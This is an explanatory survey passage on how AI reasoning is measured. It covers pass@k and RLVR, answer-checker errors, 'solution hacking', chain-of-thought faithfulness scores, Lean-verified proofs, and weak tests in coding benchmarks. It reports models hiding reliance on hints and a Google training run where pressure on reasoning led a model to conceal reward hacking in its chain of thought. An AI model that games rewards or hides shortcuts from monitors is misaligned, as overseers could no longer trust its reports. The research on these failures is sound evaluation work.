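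Answer-checking programs can also make a model appear unable to solve a problem, even in 1,024 attempts, when its answers are correct. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found seven ways in which common programs reject correct answers. Some read only the first number that the model marks as its answer, even if the model later corrects it. Others require the word "Answer" or a particular order for three numbers when any order is correct.

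### Why training can lose rare solutions, and how it might add new ones

The formula for advantages suggests how RLVR could lose solutions. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, all eight attempts in a group will fail about 92% of the time, and the problem then has no direct effect on training. Meanwhile, training on other problems changes the model and may remove the rare solution before the reward can strengthen it.

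*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) proposes this explanation and a remedy. If the base model fails all eight trial attempts at a problem, the modified training method doesn't reward or penalise answers to that problem. It only discourages the model from moving away from its original behaviour on it. Over three training runs on olympiad-level problems, ordinary GRPO reduced pass@256 from 69.1% to an average of 68.3%, while the modified method raised it to 73.0%. The modified method also had the higher pass@1, 29.0% compared with 25.1%.

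Zhou reports that the losses were concentrated in problems that the base model solved rarely, but at least about once in 500 attempts. On these, GRPO lowered pass@256 by 39 points. That figure may be unreliable, because the paper reports an average of 654 lost problems of this kind but only 201 in the whole set of 3,000. These numbers can't both be right if they count the same thing. The scores of the base model and the first GRPO run also match Yue and colleagues' published scores to the decimal, so this isn't clearly an independent replication. The explanation is still plausible, because it follows from how GRPO treats a group of attempts with no successes.

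RLVR can't reinforce correct solutions that a model never produces, so another approach is to show the model some. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave each model 256 attempts at its training problems to find those at the edge of its ability. They trained it on a teacher model's worked solutions to 20 of these, then used RLVR, and repeated the process twice. Across five models and three benchmarks, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points.

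Of the 538 test problems that the base models had failed in all 256 attempts, the new method solved 226. But 350 problems were still unsolved in total, so the trained models must also have failed 38 problems that the base models had solved. The net gain is large, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone can widen coverage, because the teacher supplied new reasoning first. Cai and colleagues also checked only final answers.

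Some of their starting scores are suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which Wen and colleagues had trusted to judge AIME solutions, scored 0% on AIME 2024 with one attempt and 16.7% with 256 attempts. A token limit or an answer format may have lowered its scores, and part of the later gain could then come from removing that obstacle.

Results for ordinary RLVR also varied widely around the average of −0.5. RLVR raised pass@256 in seven of the fifteen combinations of model and benchmark, lowered it in six and left it unchanged in two. The Llama model fell from 73.6% to 55.4% on MATH500, while a Qwen3 model rose from 12.2% to 36.7% on AIME 2025. Whether RLVR widens or narrows coverage seems to depend on the model and the training, even when the measure stays the same.

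### Pass@k as a training target

If RLVR tends to sacrifice coverage, an obvious remedy is to reward pass@k directly. Yu (2025), in *Pass@k Metric for RLVR*, argues that this won't help a model discover new solutions. For a single problem with success rate *p*, the gradient, which is the direction in which training adjusts the model, is

$$\nabla\,\text{pass@}k = k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla p$$

The gradient for pass@k therefore points the same way as the gradient for pass@1 and differs only in size. When *p* is close to zero, the multiplier is nearly *k*, but the model rarely produces a correct attempt, so the estimated gradient is usually zero and multiplying it by *k* has no effect. When *p* is close to 1, the multiplier is close to zero. Yu concludes that pass@k is useful as a diagnostic, because a large gap between it and pass@1 reveals correct solutions that the model produces only occasionally,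 and that training should encourage exploration in other ways.

The argument is convincing for problems the model never solves but weaker for those it solves occasionally, because the multiplier changes how much each problem counts when training combines them. With *k* = 8, the multiplier is 3.83 for a problem with a 10% success rate and 0.013 for one with a 60% success rate, so it is nearly 300 times as large for the harder problem. This weighting could help preserve rare solutions, though it can't create them. It would also preserve lucky guesses, which earn the same reward.

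### Which claims depend on the measure

The claim that RLVR makes models succeed more often on problems like those they trained on holds under every measure here. The gain appears in pass@1, in Cover@τ and, on AIME, in CoT-Pass@k. Format accounts for some, but not all, of the gain in small models after short training. The hand checks, the programming results and the 29 GSM8K problems also provide good evidence that base models can already produce valid solutions to many of the problems that training seems to fix.

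The claim that training narrows a model's reasoning depends on measuring ability by pass@k at a large *k*. The opposite claim, that training improves reasoning at every *k*, depends on a judge's verdicts about one pair of models on two exams. Anyone who rejects both measures has little basis for either claim on short-answer mathematics.

Programming results are harder to dismiss as guesswork, but they are mixed. Yue and colleagues found that base models overtook trained ones on code as well. Wen and colleagues cite AceReason-Nemotron, a model that Nvidia researchers trained by RLVR on mathematics and code, which kept its lead over its starting model on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. Since guessing can't easily explain either result, the difference more likely comes from the models, their training data and how long they were trained. All the models in these comparisons are small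 by current standards, with at most 32 billion parameters in the studies by Yue and Wen and at most 8 billion in most of the later ones.

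## Why correct steps may not show the ability being tested

A judge that could always tell whether each step of a solution follows from the ones before it would fix most of the flaws in CoT-Pass@k, but a high score could still mislead. A model can reach the answer by valid steps that avoid the skill the problem was written to test. It can get each step right when asked for it separately and still fail the whole problem. And the reasoning it writes down may not be what led it to the answer.

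### Valid steps that avoid the skill

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) use "solution hacking" to mean reaching the correct answer but replacing the reasoning the problem targets with a shortcut at an essential step. A solution can differ from the reference solution without being a hack. To distinguish the two, they ask whether the shortcut replaces a step the problem was meant to test, whether it avoids the targeted skill or only uses it in another way, and whether the reasoning establishes the answer or only shows that a candidate answer fits some of the conditions.

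In the main example from Ren and colleagues, the problem gives a 32-digit number that is the product of six consecutive primes and asks for those primes. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162.3, tested the odd numbers between 200,130 and 200,200 for primality, and multiplied sets of neighbouring primes until one set gave the right product. Ren and colleagues call this a hack because the model used a numerical search instead of the number theory that the problem was meant to test.

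Shortcuts in other subjects rely more on memory. Asked to identify a thallium salt, a model recalled thallium sulphate and checked that it contains the required 81% thallium by mass. It didn't calculate the figures for the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%), so it hadn't ruled them out. Another model, asked to derive the shape of a hanging elastic rope, got stuck, wrote that it remembered the answer was a parabola, and added two lines of justification.

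Ren and colleagues had PhD-level experts label 300 solutions by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The experts found hacks in 35.2% of the solutions, but that figure doesn't estimate how often hacks normally occur, because the sample deliberately included many solutions that an earlier detector had flagged. The researchers used the labels to tune a new detector, in which up to three language models read the problem and the solution, without the answer key, and vote on whether the solution contains a hack. No model votes on its own solutions. The last column below covers only the strongest current version of each model family.

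| Problems | Solutions flagged, all models | Solutions flagged, strongest versions |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook problems and easy competition problems | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Olympiad-level problems | 28.3% | 16.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) | 37.4% | 26.3% |

These shares include solutions with wrong answers, although a hack is defined as having a right one. On the two harder groups, the detector flagged 60.4% of GPT-4.1's solutions, but only about 7% of those had the correct answer. The share of correct answers that the detector flagged is a better guide to how much hacking inflates a score. It ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1.

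The detector found 61% of the hacks that the experts had confirmed and wrongly flagged 17% of the solutions they considered clean. With these error rates, false alarms outnumber missed hacks whenever hacks make up less than about 30% of solutions, so in those cases it doesn't follow that the measured rates are lower bounds, as Ren and colleagues conclude all of theirs are. Undercounting does seem likely on the hard problems, though. When the researchers corrected the earlier detector's rates for its measured errors, allowing for how they had chosen the sample, the estimates for the three strongest models rose in every subject. In mathematics, the estimate rose from 31% to about 37%.

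Ordinary step-level scoring is a poor substitute for this detector. Ren and colleagues tried a step checker, similar to those that *ProcessBench* tests, on 109 hacked and 117 honest solutions, all with correct answers. It reported errors in 53% of the honest ones. They give its precision (the share of flagged solutions that were hacks) as about 42%, though their counts imply 60% (93 of 155). At either figure, a flag is weak evidence that a solution is a hack.

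Few hacks seem to consist entirely of valid steps, since the checker passed only 16 of the 109 (14.7%). It probably flagged some of the other 93 wrongly, as it did with so many honest solutions. But most hacks may well contain gaps that a careful step-by-step marker would penalise anyway.

The researchers tested how much of a score depends on shortcuts by telling models not to use them and letting them reply that they couldn't solve a problem rigorously. On a hard set of mathematics problems, the strictest instruction cut accuracy from 50.6% to 37.3%. The share of answers that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell less, from 41.2% to 35.2%. Models declined to answer 27.3% of the problems, compared with none without the instruction.

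Ren and colleagues infer that much of the lost score had depended on shortcuts. On these figures, shortcuts account for 7.3 of the 13.3 lost points, a little over half, and hack-free solutions for the other 6.0. The paper's detailed results for mathematics are more favourable to the instruction. In these, accuracy fell from 52.8% to 44.0% and hack-free accuracy from 41.8% to 40.6%, so hack-free solutions account for only 1.2 of the 8.8 lost points. The two sets of figures give different estimates of how many hack-free solutions the instruction suppressed, but in both, models mostly replaced shortcuts with refusals. On olympiad-level mathematics, a milder instruction raised hack-free accuracy from 51.9% to 56.2%, so some models had evidently taken shortcuts on problems that they could solve properly.

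### When search is a fair method

People search, guess and check all the time, and many problems have no better method. Ren and colleagues accept this, and their rules let a solver test candidate roots of an equation or go through a list of cases if this is an accepted method for the problem and the search covers every possibility. The solver may also use a numerical calculation to confirm a result it has already derived.

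Their main example shows how hard this rule is to apply. A whole number can be written as a product of primes in only one way, apart from the order. Once the model has found six primes with the right product, no other answer is possible, so the search is a complete proof. The only remaining objection is that the problem's author had a different method in mind.

The thallium solution is incomplete because the model never showed that the other salts fail the test. A strict marker would deduct points for that gap regardless of which skill the question was meant to assess. The term "solution hacking" therefore covers both incomplete arguments, which are unsound successes in the sense used earlier, and complete arguments that use a method the question's author didn't want.

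When the argument is complete, the fault lies mostly with the benchmark. An author who wants to test number theory should write a problem that a short search can't solve, or say which methods are allowed. The choice of answer format may also help. The detector flagged 42% of solutions to the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam but 16% on PHYBench, a physics benchmark that is also very hard. Ren and colleagues offer the possible explanation that integers are easier to find by trial than formulas.

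Whether a complete search should count also depends on what the score is for. A search is enough for someone who needs the prime factors of a number, but it provides very little evidence about whether the model can prove new results about primes.

### Solving the parts but not the whole

Scoring steps individually can also overstate what a model can do with a complete problem. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 354 competition-style mathematics problems. GPT-5.4 Thinking split each problem into milestones, which are intermediate questions whose answers a program can check. Six other models, with 8 to 671 billion parameters, then attempted each milestone on its own. They also attempted the full problem without help, with the milestones, and with the milestones and their answers. Each model had eight attempts at each milestone and each version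 of the full problem, and one correct attempt counted as solving it.

The researchers say a model has a "composition gap" on a problem if it solves every milestone separately but never solves the full problem, even when given the milestone answers. This was the most common failure for every model and occurred on 33% to 48% of the problems.

Giving the model the milestone answers is essential to this test. Suppose a model solves each of three milestones a quarter of the time. With eight attempts at each milestone, it will pass all three separate tests about 73% of the time. But it will get all three right in a single attempt only once in 64, so eight attempts at the full problem will include such a success only about 12% of the time. The model could easily fail the full problem without any particular difficulty in combining steps. If it still fails after receiving the milestone answers, unreliable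 milestones can't be the reason.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether the help worked only because it made the prompt longer or encouraged the model to plan. The table shows how many problems one model solved on each set. For MATH500, a problem counts as solved only if at least three of the eight attempts were correct.

| Help given | Main set (354 problems) | MATH500 (35 problems) | AIME 2024 and 2025 (38 problems) |
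|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 3 | 2 |
| Milestones from a different problem | 78 | 2 | 5 |
| General advice to break the problem down | 96 | 2 | 5 |
| Correct milestones | 123 | 15 | 17 |
| Correct milestones with wrong answers | 119 | 13 | 14 |
| Correct milestones with correct answers | 140 | 15 | 15 |

A relevant plan clearly helped, while an irrelevant or general one didn't help much. The answers gave some extra benefit on the main set but none on the other two. Even wrong answers did little harm, which suggests that these models often struggled to plan a solution but could do much of the calculation themselves.

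The composition gap is probably smaller than the headline range suggests, for two reasons. A language model reviewed the cases and attributed 22% to 29% of them, depending on the model tested, to grading errors or wrongly formatted answers. Removing these cases reduced the range to 24% to 37%. Some of the teacher's plans also left out a necessary step.

The shares come from problems that the researchers picked to show this kind of failure. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model had failed each one in eight direct attempts, although it could solve the milestones. An ordinary benchmark would probably show fewer such failures.

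The separate tests also leave out the last step, which turns the milestones into the final answer, because testing it alone would give that answer away. "Every step" therefore means every step except the last, which may be the hardest. Difficulty with that step could count as a failure to combine results or as an ordinary failure to solve a hard step.

A small retest gives more direct evidence. The researchers took 18 problems on which their audit of one 8-billion-parameter model had found a genuine failure to combine steps, and gave the milestone answers to a different model, Qwen3-8B. That model solved 16 of the problems at least once. Five of the 18 had faulty reference answers. One problem clearly shows the gap between solving steps and combining them. Qwen3-8B solved both milestones in all eight separate attempts, but failed all eight attempts at the full problem when given both answers.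 With the same help, gpt-oss-20b solved the full problem six times out of eight, so the information provided was sufficient.

The gap is therefore real, but the evidence doesn't show how common it is. It mainly affects benchmarks that test steps in isolation or average step scores. Grading the complete solution would catch these failures, because the model never solves the full problem. Testing steps separately is still useful for diagnosis. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest accuracy per attempt without help (28.4%, compared with 25.7% for gpt-oss-20b), but gpt-oss-20b solved more of the problems with at least one level of help (60.5%, compared with 51.7%).

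### Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

A model may write a complete and valid solution that had little to do with how it reached its answer. Researchers call a reasoning chain faithful if it reflects what determined the answer. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that chains can be unfaithful. When they gave models example questions that biased them towards particular answers, the models justified those answers without mentioning the bias. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, a 2026 study of how far models depend on their chains, cites a later finding by Chen and colleagues that reasoning models that relied on a hint admitted it less than 20% of the time.

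In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested the faithfulness of a model's chain of thought by cutting it short and making the model answer immediately, or by inserting a mistake and letting the model continue. If the answer doesn't change, the model probably didn't need the altered part. In some cases accuracy fell, so at least some of the written reasoning seems to matter. Pfau and colleagues later found that a model can carry out hidden computation while producing meaningless filler tokens. A longer chain may therefore help a model by giving it more computation, whatever the words in it mean.

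Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, turned the first of Lanham's tests into a score called causal importance of reasoning, or CIR. They cut a chain of *T* tokens after each token *k* and measure the probability *p<sub>k</sub>* that the model then gives the answer it gave in the full attempt. They compare it with *p<sub>T</sub>*, the probability after the whole chain:

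$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}\big(\text{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\text{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. A Bernoulli distribution has only two outcomes, here giving that answer or not giving it. Suppose the probability of giving it is 0.05 for the first half of the chain and 0.95 after that. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence is 0.71 in the first half and 0 in the second, so CIR is about 0.36. If the probability is 0.95 from the start, CIR is 0, because the chain made no difference to the answer.

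Their other score, sufficiency of reasoning, tests whether someone else could follow the chain. They delete the answer from the chain and ask another language model to work it out, once with the original question and once from the chain alone. The chain scores 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. The test is lenient because a reader can reach the answer from a chain that leaves out necessary steps.

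Yu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 40 kinds of puzzle and calculation, using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The causal importance of the model's reasoning decreased on 19 tasks, and its sufficiency decreased on 17. By the end of training, the causal importance score (CIR) was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. On a matrix puzzle, for example, accuracy improved while the written reasoning shrank to a vague plan that omitted the intermediate matrices.

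A low CIR doesn't prove that the chain was useless. When the researchers cut the chain off, the model may work out the answer another way, even if it would otherwise have used the chain. They therefore also trained the model to answer without writing any reasoning. On the tasks where both scores ended low, this model did about as well as the one that wrote chains, and on average slightly better. On the other tasks, writing a chain improved accuracy by about 18 points. This is stronger evidence that the model didn't need its chain on some tasks, but these are mostly puzzles that a 3-billion-parameter model could already partly solve, so the results may not apply to problems too hard to solve without written reasoning.

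### A flaw in tests that corrupt the chain

Tests that corrupt a reasoning chain can also make the wrong part look important. Many benchmark solutions end with a line such as "The answer is 24", and a model can copy that line and ignore everything before it. Garcia (2026) tested this in *The Last Word Often Wins* by giving models worked GSM8K solutions with errors in the first, middle or last third.

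For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, errors in the last third cut accuracy from 97% to 21%, while errors in the first two thirds had no measurable effect. Most of that drop came from the answer line, so it is weak evidence that the essential reasoning comes at the end. When Garcia removed only the answer line, the same errors in the last third cut accuracy from 96% to 92%, a drop of 4 points instead of 76.

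Garcia then varied the reasoning and the answer line independently. The table gives the share of final answers that were correct, with 300 questions in each case.

| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 100% | 40% |
| Corrupted reasoning | 95% | 2% |

The answer line mattered far more than the reasoning, but the effect depended on the model's size. Several models with about 7 billion parameters nearly always followed a wrong answer line, whereas a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model followed it only 1% of the time and gave the correct answer 94% of the time. Judges of reasoning are also biased towards the final answer, as Section 5 explains.

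These experiments mostly show how models read solutions they are given, which may differ from how they write their own. Garcia found that models generating their own reasoning had settled on an answer early in fewer than 5% of cases. A model may therefore calculate step by step as it writes, yet copy the last line when it reads a finished solution. On artificial problems without an answer line, errors in the first third of the reasoning cut another small model's accuracy from 80% to about 3%, so the reasoning can strongly affect the answer.

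Garcia recommends that such studies measure how well the model does from the question alone, record where the chain gives the answer, and corrupt every part of the chain. The same concern applies to CIR, because Yu and colleagues delete the answer from the chain when they measure sufficiency but don't include this step in their definition of CIR. A chain that gives its answer only near the end could therefore have a high CIR because of that one line.

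### Validity and use

Whether an argument is valid is a separate question from whether the model used it. In the opening example, a model might rely completely on the false theorem about powers of 7. CIR would then be high, because removing the theorem would change the model's answer. Sufficiency would be high too, because another reader would get the same answer from the chain, even though the argument is invalid.

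Conversely, a model that has memorised the answer might write a flawless derivation before giving it. A marker should accept the derivation, but CIR would be close to zero because the model would have given the same answer without it.

A competent reader can tell from the text whether an argument is valid, but not whether the model used it to reach its answer, because the same words could accompany different internal processes. Testing whether the model used the argument requires an experiment, such as changing the written steps or measuring the model's internal activity. Even then, the result may depend on details like the line that states the answer.

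For many purposes, a derivation only needs to be valid. A mathematician, for example, can rely on a correct proof however the model found it. A valid derivation is also evidence of ability because, unless the model copied it from memory, it had to produce each step, even if something else had already determined the final answer. Unfaithful reasoning is therefore a weaker objection to a benchmark that grades proofs than to one that treats the chain as an explanation of a short answer.

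Faithfulness matters more for predicting what the model will do next. If the model got its answer from memory or from a hint in the prompt, a sound derivation doesn't show that it will succeed without that help. Faithfulness also matters to people who read chains of thought to catch cheating, since a model can cheat without writing about it.

### What happens when training targets the steps

Training can make written reasoning more useful. When Yu and colleagues added either CIR or sufficiency to the reward for correct answers, both scores generally improved and accuracy stayed about the same. Because a model might raise its sufficiency score just by repeating the question in its chain, they also used a stricter version that removes such repetition, and the gains remained. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes another way to train for this, in which information relevant to the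 answer has to pass through the chain instead of going directly from the question to the answer.

Training on examples of good reasoning also raised CIR and sufficiency. On eight tasks where both scores had been close to zero, Yu and colleagues first trained the model on 64 reasoning chains from a stronger model, without final answers, and then used RLVR. CIR rose to about 0.4 and sufficiency to about 0.65. Without the examples, CIR ended at about 0.05 and sufficiency below 0.1.

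These rewards still don't test whether the reasoning is valid. A model could earn them with a false theorem if it really uses the theorem and a reader can follow it. It might also raise CIR by holding back an answer it could have given earlier until the end of the chain. The stricter sufficiency test wouldn't detect this delay.

Penalising what a model writes carries a different risk, because the model may learn to stop mentioning bad behaviour without stopping it. Google published evidence of this in October 2026, when it released Gemini 4 Argon. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduces the model's safety work. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). They concern reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward through a shortcut instead of doing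 the task as intended.

Google analysed a small training run, separate from its production models, that put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, but signs of it in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. If the 26% rise applies to the shortcuts themselves, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, and the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46.

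In a comparable run where the training process couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate. This supports Google's view that pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning them. The evidence comes from only two small runs, so the effect could be much larger or smaller elsewhere.

This pressure arises only if developers tune models against the benchmark's step scores (see Section 4). They could reduce it by keeping the step grader out of training, and by grading a separate written solution without rewarding or penalising the model's working. The written solution would still have to be valid, but training would be less likely to teach the model to hide a guess or a shortcut in its working.

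## When eventual success is the right thing to measure

Most of the objections so far apply when people treat a success as evidence of how a model reasons, but sometimes they just want the success. A mathematician with a proof of an open conjecture doesn't mind that the first 999 drafts failed, and a thief who has found the combination of a safe doesn't mind the wrong guesses. For them, pass@k is close to the right measure, provided they can recognise a success.

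### Proofs that a computer has checked

Formal mathematics meets this condition best. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or a model writes both the theorem and its proof in a formal language. As Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche*, every proof then has to pass a small trusted program called the kernel. The kernel applies fixed rules to check whether each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results, and it rejects the proof if any step doesn't.

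A sound proof checker never accepts an invalid proof, so a proof that a model finds on its thousandth attempt is as valid as one that it finds on its first. With most other kinds of evidence, the number of earlier failures matters. If a trial of a useless drug has a 5% chance of showing a benefit, someone who runs 20 such trials and reports the best one will have a false benefit to report 64% of the time.

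In November 2026, this kind of checking confirmed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released an AI-written proof consisting of 17 million lines of Lean. At one line a second, reading it would take more than six months without a break. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it the next day after confirming four things:

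- The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people reported that it did.
- The code proves that exact statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
- The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it.

In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) logged the checks as they finished. All 175,187 modules compiled without errors, and the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. The axiom check matters because anyone can "prove" a theorem by adding it as an axiom.

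A proof checker can have bugs, and a model with enough attempts might find one by accident. Breitner describes a short spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, after AI models became good at finding them. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit one unless someone asked it to. Using several checkers reduces the risk, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. Two of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof each come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound.

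A month earlier, AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central conjecture in computer science about a problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to determine whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition in a list, where each condition involves at most three variables. Trying every assignment takes about 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps. Faster methods exist, but under the hypothesis any method's running time must still grow exponentially with *n* in the worst case. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*, as √*n* does, for example. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm using 14 million output tokens and no human input, and the result has a Lean version.

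The paper's provenance statement doesn't include the number of other attempts that failed. That number doesn't affect whether the algorithm works, but it would help readers estimate how likely the model is to solve the next open problem.

### Whether the formal statement says what people meant

Lean can show that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement people intended, as the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The example states that *a<sup>n</sup>* + *b<sup>n</sup>* never equals *c<sup>n</sup>* when *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* are natural numbers and *n* is at least 3. This is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup>.

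That mistake does little harm, because no proof of a false statement will pass. A mistake that makes the statement too easy is worse. If a theorem accidentally assumes something impossible, such as a number that is both even and odd, any conclusion follows from it, and Lean will correctly accept a worthless proof. A model that keeps trying until something passes is likely to find such a flaw, because using it is easier than proving the intended theorem.

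The formal statement can also be correct but cover less than the paper does. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers. According to Xena, the Lean code for about 38 of the 290 results that have it doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper.

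How hard the statement is to check varies a lot. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easy to check because Mathlib already contained it. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement needs about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions.

A casual reader may misunderstand a correct statement. OpenAI announced its own refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis at about the same time as Anthropic. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider checked the Lean statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, though with a weaker bound than the paper's. He also calculated that the algorithm just tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and clauses. No computer could store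 an input that large, so although the hypothesis is false, the algorithm won't solve any practical problem faster.

In a benchmark of formal problems, people have to check each statement only once, so their work doesn't grow with *k*, the number of times the model tries to prove it. The only luck left is that a rare attempt succeeds, which is what a person looking for a proof hopes for.

### Tests that accept wrong answers

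Most checkers are weaker than Lean. Unit tests, for example, run a program on a few inputs, so a wrong program passes if it handles those inputs correctly. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that this limits what repeated sampling can achieve.

Suppose that 2% of a model's attempts at a problem are right, 1% are wrong but pass the tests, and the tests reject the rest. The user keeps the first attempt that passes. Whenever an attempt passes, it is twice as likely to be right as wrong, so one accepted answer in three is wrong, whether it came on the first attempt or the thousandth. In general, if an attempt is right and accepted with probability *v*, and wrong but accepted with probability *f*, the chance of ending up with a right answer within *k* attempts is

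$$\frac{v}{v+f}\left(1-(1-v-f)^k\right)$$

The first factor is the share of passing answers that are right. The second is the chance that at least one answer passes, and it is the only one of the two that rises with more attempts.

| Attempts allowed | Something passes the tests | Accepted answer is right | Accepted answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 2% | 1% |
| 10 | 26% | 18% | 9% |
| 100 | 95% | 63% | 32% |
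| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 67% | 33% |

A benchmark using the same tests would report the second column as pass@k. A stronger model that is right 70% of the time on its first attempt would beat the weak model whenever both had the same number of attempts, but its first-attempt score would be lower than the weak model's score at 100 attempts.

Across a benchmark, the share of accepted answers that are wrong can also rise with *k*. Suppose half the problems are easy, with *v* = 0.8, and half are hard, with *v* = 0.02, while *f* is 0.01 for both. With one attempt per problem, 2.4% of accepted answers are wrong. With unlimited attempts, 17% are, because the model solves most of the easy problems on the first attempt and later acceptances come mainly from the hard ones.

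Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern in real programs. They drew at least 200 attempts per HumanEval problem from models of different strengths, then ran the programs that passed the original tests against a much larger set of tests. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. Several of these models could not have matched GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy even with unlimited attempts.

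They also worked out how many attempts are worth making if a wrong accepted answer does harm. A correct program earned 1 point, an accepted faulty one lost a fixed number of points, and ending with no accepted program earned 0. When a faulty program lost 4 points, the best number of attempts was at most 5 for all four models they compared, even though making an attempt carried no penalty. The mixture of easy and hard problems above shows why. The first three attempts gain more on the easy problems than they lose on the hard ones. By the fourth, most of the easy problems are finished, and each further attempt loses points on average.

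The best number of attempts isn't always that small. For some models, the share of faulty programs rose slowly, so many more attempts were worthwhile, particularly when a faulty program did little harm. The experiments used only short Python problems and models that are now old. But the ceiling doesn't depend on the model's age, because it follows from the formula whenever *f* is above zero.

### Faulty patches in newer benchmarks

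Benchmarks based on real software have the same weakness. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 issues from open-source projects, and a system solves one by writing a code change (a patch) that passes the project's tests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) estimated that 11.0% of passing patches were wrong, which raised the scores of the systems it studied by 6.4 points on average.

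*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) looked for faults more aggressively. The researchers had a language model write patches that looked plausible but were wrong, and then write new tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. In one task, a program has to convert a password to text before using it. The original tests tried only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. The researchers tried to remove tests that only the reference solution could pass, but any that remained would reject some correct patches.

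Each system on that leaderboard submits one patch per task. If systems could keep submitting patches until one passed, a larger share of the passing patches would probably be wrong, for the reason Stroebl and colleagues give.

Patches that pass the tests can also be unusable without being wrong. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers of three projects to review 296 AI-written patches, along with human patches that the projects had originally accepted, without knowing which were which. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. After adjusting for this, METR concluded that about half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not be merged. Some objections were about code quality, not what the code did. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their work after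 feedback.

Tests can also be too strict. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor, are broken. Weak tests were the main fault in 4.1% of tasks according to an AI-assisted review and 9.4% according to human engineers. Other tasks had tests that required details the instructions never mentioned. A user who keeps trying may eventually pass such a test because one attempt happens to include the hidden detail. Pass@k then rises even though the model is no better at programming.

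Someone fixing a new bug usually has no official tests, so coding agents write their own. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such tests work on 619 tasks, using 82,579 patches that the official tests had sorted into right and wrong. GPT-5.6-sol's tests rejected 88.6% of the wrong patches but accepted only 50.2% of the right ones. They both reproduced the original bug and judged every patch correctly on only 9.2% of tasks.

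Whether tests like these are good enough depends on how often the model is right to begin with. If 30% of its patches are right, and every wrong patch the tests don't reject is accepted, about 35% of the accepted patches will be wrong, compared with 70% if every patch were accepted. If only 2% are right, about 92% of the accepted patches will be wrong. These figures are rough because they apply average rates to every task and treat the official tests as correct. Still, a checker that works well for a strong model may be nearly useless when correct patches are rare.

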